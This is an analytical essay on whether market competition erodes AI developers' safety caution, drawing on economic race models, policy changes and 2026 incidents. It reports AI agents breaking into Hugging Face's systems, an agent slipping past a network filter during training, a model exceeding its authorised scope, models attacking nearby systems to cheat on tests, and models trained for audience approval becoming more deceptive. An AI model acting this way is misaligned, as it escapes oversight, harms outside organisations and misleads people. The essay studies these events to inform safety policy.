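A related problem arises inside the developer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study employees who divide their effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus for an easily measured task draws effort away from the others. This helps explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff respond strongly to bonuses.

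Suppose the developer's engineers have 40 hours a week to divide between raising the agent's savings and looking for rare failures. If the developer pays them a bonus on savings, each hour they spend looking for failures costs them money. If they earn a fixed salary, they lose no pay by looking, and those who care about their work will probably spend some time on it.

The developer can offer its staff a fixed salary, but its own customers pay for the results they can measure, and they do so more strictly when they can easily switch to a rival. In the example of the two developers, choosing Unrestricted would win no business if customers never switched. Competition therefore acts on the developer much as a bonus acts on an engineer. This is only an analogy, since Holmstrom and Milgrom studied contracts within organisations rather than markets. It also assumes that performance and safety compete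 for the same hours. Where the same work improves both, a bonus for performance would also improve safety.

### Racing for a prize

Formal models of AI races usually omit customers and focus on the value of being first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

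Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win. But if it does win, which happens one time in *n*, its chance of causing a disaster is higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

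or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the probability of disaster in four cases, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know all capabilities |
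|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risk to stay ahead, and a team that learns it is weak takes more risk to catch up.

The teams in the model understand the danger perfectly and suffer from any disaster they cause, but they still take risks because they dislike losing to a rival. So competitors can give up caution even when they see its benefits. The model is extreme, since only one team can win and each team chooses its level of safety only once. Two companies that sell purchasing agents are in a milder contest, because the loser can improve its product and win customers back.

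*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which firms try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

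Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. Every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster, and the winner gains 40 if there is none. A firm's expected value is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30 if it wins the race and −50 if it loses. The firm would rather that nobody built AGI, but if a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm would rather win.

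The expected loss of 50 from a disaster appears on both sides of that comparison, so it cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* bases its account of the race between countries on the same kind of cancellation. But the loss cancels only if the danger is the same whatever the firm does. If dropping out would lead the firm's rival to take more care, and this halved the chance of a disaster, dropping out would be worth −25, which is better than winning.

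Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner but does not always make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with few firms.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons to race that other models often combine. Firms want the gains sooner, ignore the harm to others, and want to take the prize from their rivals. Liability addresses only the harm to others. Reducing the advantage of being first would weaken the contest for the prize but would not make a developer care about patients.

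### When rivals wait for each other

The model by Choi and colleagues is closer to an ordinary market, and competition in it can delay a launch as well as hasten it. Two firms each have a new AI technology that may be unsafe. A firm can launch early, or test the technology privately and launch later if the test finds nothing wrong. Launching an unsafe technology causes an immediate catastrophe, and the firm pays its liability and withdraws. A firm that launches a safe technology early keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

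The table works through three cases with their formulas. One unit is the profit a firm makes from a safe technology in one period when it has the market to itself. A catastrophe costs a firm one unit if it is alone in the market and half a unit if it shares the market. Later profits count as much as earlier ones.

| | Race | Fear of missing out | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a technology is unsafe | 55% | 55% | 60% |
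| Chance that testing reveals the danger | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Early firm's later market share | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Are both technologies safe or unsafe together? | Always | Independent | Always |
| Each firm's profit if both wait | 0.225 | 0.349 | 0.069 |
| Each firm's profit if both launch early | 0.175 | 0.299 | 0.100 |
| A firm's profit if it launches alone | 0.260 | 0.310 | 0.040 |
| A firm's profit if it waits while its rival launches | 0.090 | 0.288 | 0.160 |

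The race is another prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by launching early whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both waited. When the firms fear missing out, each does best by matching the other, so they may both wait or both launch, depending on what each expects of the other.

In the free-riding case, neither firm wants to launch first, because the other could wait to see whether the shared technology is safe before entering. Both therefore wait and earn 0.069 each, although they would earn 0.100 each if both launched. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because it lowers the firms' combined profit. But if a catastrophe would greatly harm other people, society is better off when both firms wait, so competition makes them safer than a cartel would in this case.

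As the chance that a technology is unsafe rises, firms in the model go from racing to free riding, until finally none would launch early, with or without competition. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that keep advancing while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a danger that grows with the gap. The firms race perpetually if the risk of disaster is low, may race or hold back if it is intermediate, and do not race perpetually if it is high.

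Competition is therefore more likely to erode caution when the benefits of caution are hard to see, but it does not always do so. Caution may survive competition if a developer expects to bear enough of the loss, if being first brings little advantage, or if an inspector can check what customers cannot.

The case of the purchasing agent is less reassuring than these models, because its catastrophe is rare. In the model of Choi and colleagues, as in Gans's, early use soon reveals whether a technology is safe, but a hack that happens once in 70 years probably wouldn't occur during early use. A developer that watched a rival's agent for a year would therefore gain little by waiting, but would still lose customers to the rival. The firms in all these models also know how likely a disaster is. Developers who underestimate a serious danger will behave as if the risk were low, which is when racing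 is most likely. Choi and colleagues also leave out how much firms invest in making their technology safe, so their results are more about when firms launch than about how conservative they are.

### Caution that sells

Those who expect competition to improve safety argue that caution often doesn't lower visible performance. In the best-of-N experiments, for example, moderate caution made answers more accurate. Customers also notice ordinary failures, and a network whose nurses keep throwing away torn gloves will look for another agent. Competition should therefore support caution that visibly improves results and threaten only the caution that guards against rare failures.

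Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the competitive pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for aligning them. His main example is Petri, an AI system that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, which a separate model then scores. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave the company an imperfect but very useful measure to improve on. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI.

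If Rinehart is right, such tools weaken the argument at its most important point. They let managers and customers compare some safety work that nobody could measure before, so competition can reward it. However, falling scores during a period of competition do not show that competition caused the fall. The companies might have improved their models for other reasons, or improved them faster without rivals. The score is also a proxy, so a developer that trains its models to improve it may not fix failures that the test misses. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

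He also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people often cannot know in advance what will make them safer. They have to search for it, and each mistake they correct makes the next one easier to correct. On this view, a developer that stops because it fears the next step also gives up the knowledge it would need to take that step safely. Like other arguments for learning by doing, this one works well for mistakes such as false quotes and torn gloves but is much weaker for a rare catastrophe.

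### Whether one developer can slow the others

According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one AI company convincingly commits to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off.

Whether a promise to hold back works depends on the kind of contest. If one of the two purchasing-agent developers promised to stay at Moderate, it would give its rival a reason to choose Unrestricted and earn 12 million dollars instead of 9.7 million. The same is true of the race in Choi and colleagues' model. But where firms launch early for fear of missing out, a firm that is sure its rival will wait earns 0.349 by waiting and only 0.310 by launching, so a believable promise from one firm is enough to keep both from launching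 early. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

The promise has to be believable, and rivals may be no better than customers at seeing whether a developer is careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble holding back together if each can hide its internal capabilities for a time. By contrast, information increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, because the teams act only once and can use it only to decide how much to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed, so each can respond if it sees the other accelerate. Companies that release new models every few months are more like these firms, so openness about capabilities looks helpful on balance.

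One developer may go ahead even if most hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers judge the danger independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that Unrestricted is safe. The chance that at least one releases an unrestricted agent is then 67 per cent. Customers may move to that developer, and the others will have to decide whether to follow.

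An enforceable rule that binds every developer avoids this problem and removes the penalty for being the only cautious firm. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be why some AI companies call for regulation while investing billions of dollars to compete. A company that wants to be more careful but cannot afford to do so alone has a commercial reason to want the same limits for everyone.

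## Evidence on competition and caution among AI developers

In models of competition, caution can erode in some markets and survive in others, so we have to look at what developers have done. The clearest evidence for erosion came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind. Later that year, while competing for the same customers, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their training, and OpenAI also held back a new model.

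### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A seller of purchasing agents would make a similar commitment by promising to stay at Moderate whatever its rivals sold.

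The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has no such unconditional promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers, and that if a careful one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

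The promises that remain depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
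| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The version Anthropic issued in July 2026 still had an appendix on competitors.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case the erosion argument is about. If Anthropic goes ahead in such a race partly because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, it has promised to publish its reasoning. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, its board and a separate oversight trust also have to approve.

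However, citing competition as a reason does not prove that it was the motive. A company could blame its rivals when it drops a commitment that has become awkward for any reason, and Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too when it announced the new policy. It said that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and it cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign states "currently not possible". Pausing until an impossible standard is met would mean stopping indefinitely, so a company without rivals might also have withdrawn the promise to pause.

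Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution but had only a weak case for asking others to do the same. This supports the premise that the benefits of caution are hard to see, though in this case even the developer could not see them clearly.

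Anthropic withdrew a promise about the future but committed to maintaining or improving the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had activated in May 2025, which it says came at a reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Rivals therefore copied Anthropic's caution while the cost was fairly low, and Anthropic gave up the promise when it expected the cost to rise.

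### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to language models when developers train them to win customers, voters or followers. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

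For each training item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom gave an opinion of both messages and chose one. In one method, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message that most of them chose. In a second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the 20 people's opinions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the test messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

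| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

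The rate rose in nine of the ten cases, although the models were told to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model invented a silicone material for a watch case. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Simulated readers preferred the trained Qwen's social media posts to the original model's about 57.5 per cent of the time. El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the trained Llama, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

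The paper's most striking figure, a 189 per cent rise in social media disinformation, is an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Winning and deceiving are also less closely linked than the title suggests. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products 57 per cent more often but won almost no extra sales, with a 50.08 per cent win rate against the original model. Llama won more readers on social media while spreading less disinformation. Some of the deception may therefore be a side effect of training that didn't help the models win.

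The experiment is good evidence that optimising for what an audience rewards can damage qualities the audience does not check, which is a form of ordinary reward hacking. It is weaker evidence about competition between companies, because the model competed only against its own drafts during training and nobody in the experiment chose how cautious to be. A monopolist that trained a model to sell more would get the same result. El and Zou mention earlier work by Kaczér and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty (the penalty on distance from a reference policy) reduced misalignment from training but also reduced performance. A developer under pressure to show higher sales would have a reason to weaken that penalty, but establishing that developers do this would require observing them.

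### Companies that slowed down

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring. If the system raises a top-priority alarm and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it covers, and says that the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

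OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company considered its safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones. It accepted that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, and it warned them of this.

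Developers then showed more restraint. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run on 20 September got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other work in which those models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, wrote on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

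On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, the head of Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they are.

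Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes favourable replies from three rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Only Altman's reply contained a promise that anyone could check, and that promise was to allow outside scrutiny, not to slow down.

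These events are hard to reconcile with the claim that a developer in a race can never be cautious. They fit a weaker version of the erosion argument, in which competition reduces the caution whose benefit nobody sees. OpenAI slowed down after the public had seen what uncontrolled agents could do. It had not paused training when its agents misused a shared software system in May and early July, which few people outside the company could have known about. But the breach at Hugging Face was more serious than those lapses, and managers who missed the earlier warnings may not have understood them.

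### Rival explanations for the pauses

Managers may have learned that the danger was greater than they thought. In the earlier example of two developers that share a market, a developer that would lose 300 million dollars in a catastrophe chooses Moderate once its estimate of *p* exceeds about 1.85 per cent. If an incident raised that estimate from 1 to 2 per cent, the developer would become more cautious even if no customer had heard about the incident. Part of OpenAI's pause was also ordinary repair work, since any company whose agents had escaped from its own systems would have to secure those systems before continuing.

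A company might also pause to persuade US lawmakers that it doesn't need an "AI Kill Switch" law. By 10 August, they were stepping up efforts to introduce such a bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Liability for the damage already done seems a weaker explanation, because Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Fear of liability for a worse incident could still have mattered.

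Stock-market listings further complicate AI developers' motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of the document that US companies need before selling shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. A leading company may benefit if all developers slow down and their ranking stays the same. But an upcoming share sale also gives a company reasons to grow quickly, so the listing does not clearly predict more caution or less.

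The explanations predict different things, and several could be true together.

| If the main cause was | We should find that |
|---|---|
| A higher estimate of the danger | Companies pause just as long after serious internal warnings that outsiders never hear about |
| Reputation | Pauses follow press coverage more closely than severity, and customers ask about safety before they renew |
| Regulation | Pauses begin before hearings and votes, and end when bills fail |
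| Liability | Companies are more careful where victims can sue and where insurers charge more for careless practices |
| A planned listing | Companies relax after they sell their shares, and those with no plans to list pause less |

The most useful evidence would be a dated internal record of every serious warning and the company's response, including warnings that never became public. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example, because the failures occurred in internal tests. But it followed two months of public incidents, so OpenAI could have been acting out of concern about the danger, its reputation, or both. A similar decision in a year without public incidents would be more convincing. Researchers would also want to know how many customers OpenAI lost during its pauses, since a pause that loses no business is weak evidence of how a company behaves when caution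 would lose it business.

Outsiders also see a biased sample, because companies announce their pauses but have little reason to announce shortened tests or safeguards they never built. One hint of what companies leave out came in September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, saying that AI companies were putting competition before safety.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside evaluators would make the benefit of caution easier to see. Under Amodei's plan, a team from an organisation such as METR would have lasting access to a company, similar to the access its employees have. The team would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how models are trained and how the finished models behave. Similarly, regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside staff at banks. Fortune described the evaluators' access as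 permanent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

OpenAI's testing shows why access matters. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company built a test with very hard tasks that tempted models to cheat by attacking nearby systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. A customer could take this as proof that OpenAI's caution had worked, but the report that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits came four weeks later. An evaluator inside the company could have followed the new model's results during training and judged whether the test resembled real use.

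Evaluators can also help rivals trust each other. If each developer of purchasing agents would stay at Moderate as long as the other did, a credible evaluator in each company might be enough to keep both there. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, each developer earns more at Unrestricted even when it knows its rival is careful, so an evaluator who can only observe will not change what either does.

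Much depends on who appoints the evaluators and what they may publish. Anthropic's February policy bars people with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff from serving as outside reviewers of its risk reports. It lets the reviewers publish criticism as long as they protect confidential details. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, and the policy requires a review only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Embedded evaluators are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on how cautious a company is.

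### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of AI developers. Like evaluators, auditors can show how cautious a developer is. A legal requirement also covers companies that would never volunteer for an audit, including careless developers that could otherwise disclose nothing.

An audit with a fine can also change a developer's choice with a much smaller penalty than liability would need. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where *p* was 1 per cent, a developer gained 2.3 million dollars a year by moving from Moderate to Unrestricted. If a yearly audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the move, a fine of about 2.9 million dollars removes the expected gain. To get the same result from liability alone, a court would have to raise what the developer pays after a catastrophe by about 256 million dollars, because the move adds only 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance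 of one. The fine can be smaller because an auditor can check the agent's setting every year, while a court can act only after a catastrophe.

This works only if the auditors check something that affects the danger. Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own main procedures, but not of the results. A developer could pass such a review with a procedure that never catches a forger. If auditors look for a short list of safeguards, developers may also work on those and neglect the rest, as the engineers did under the bonus on savings. Nobody has yet compared developers' conduct before and after audits under the Illinois law, so the audits' effect is unknown.

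### Reports of incidents

Incident reporting helps buyers see the benefit of caution by showing how often things nearly go wrong. Suppose an Unrestricted agent commits ten serious hacks a year at each hospital network, and a Moderate agent commits one. A buyer who compared a year of reports from ten networks using each agent would see about 100 incidents for the Unrestricted agent and 10 for the Moderate one. The buyer's own network, by contrast, might run for decades without a catastrophe to learn from. Using these counts to judge the risk of catastrophe assumes that whatever prevents ordinary hacks also prevents catastrophic ones, which may not be true.

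The events of 2026 suggest that reports of an accident can affect companies other than the one that had it. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, and he used the attack as one of his two arguments for a slower pace. He also welcomed the US government's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

Reporting can put honest developers at a disadvantage, though. If one developer reports 100 incidents and its rival hides 200, customers may choose the rival. Requiring every developer to report reduces this problem, but someone still has to check that the reports are complete. Companies also cannot report what they fail to notice, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed. Embedded evaluators might help with both problems, since Amodei proposes that their job include reporting incidents.

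### Liability

Developers are assumed to bear only part of the harm they cause, and liability increases that part. It is attractive where audits are difficult because no one has to observe a developer's caution in advance. But, as in the earlier examples, it has little effect on developers that have little to lose or that underestimate *p*.

Victims also have to discover the harm and trace it to the developer. El and Zou note that the invented claim about silicone in their sales example could break US consumer law, but a customer would first have to find out that the material was different. There is no record for judging whether liability works for catastrophic hacks. The attack on Hugging Face did too little damage to test it, and OpenAI's own precautions may have been more expensive than any compensation it would have owed.

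### The White House accord and a binding pace

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei considers these steps similar to using embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

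An agreement of this kind weakens the argument that each developer's incentives will lead all of them to become less cautious. If every company signs and keeps its word, none loses customers to a less careful rival. Whether they keep their word without enforcement depends, as with one firm's promise, on the contest they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that signed would still gain by quietly moving to Unrestricted. The external auditor is therefore the most important part of the accord, provided its findings reach the other signatories or the public. Nobody yet knows whether any company has changed its behaviour because of the accord.

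Amodei also relies on a pressure that works without agreement between companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This plausibly challenges the premise that the market rewards only visible performance, because skilled researchers can judge safety work better than most customers can. However, the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, and he accepts that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom.

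In November, he proposed laws that would bind every frontier developer. The laws would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. They would also limit the speed of development, including how far AI systems may improve themselves without people. A legal limit would remove the advantage of refusing to slow down when rivals do, at least within the countries that enforce it. It would also help with his September plan, because some agreements between rivals to slow down are, in his words, "legally challenging" and need government support.

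A government that permits such agreements would have to examine their terms. In Choi and colleagues' free-riding case, for example, firms that could coordinate on profit might release an uncertain technology sooner than competing firms would. An exemption that covered only safety standards and delays, confirmed by an outside evaluator, would give companies less room to do that.
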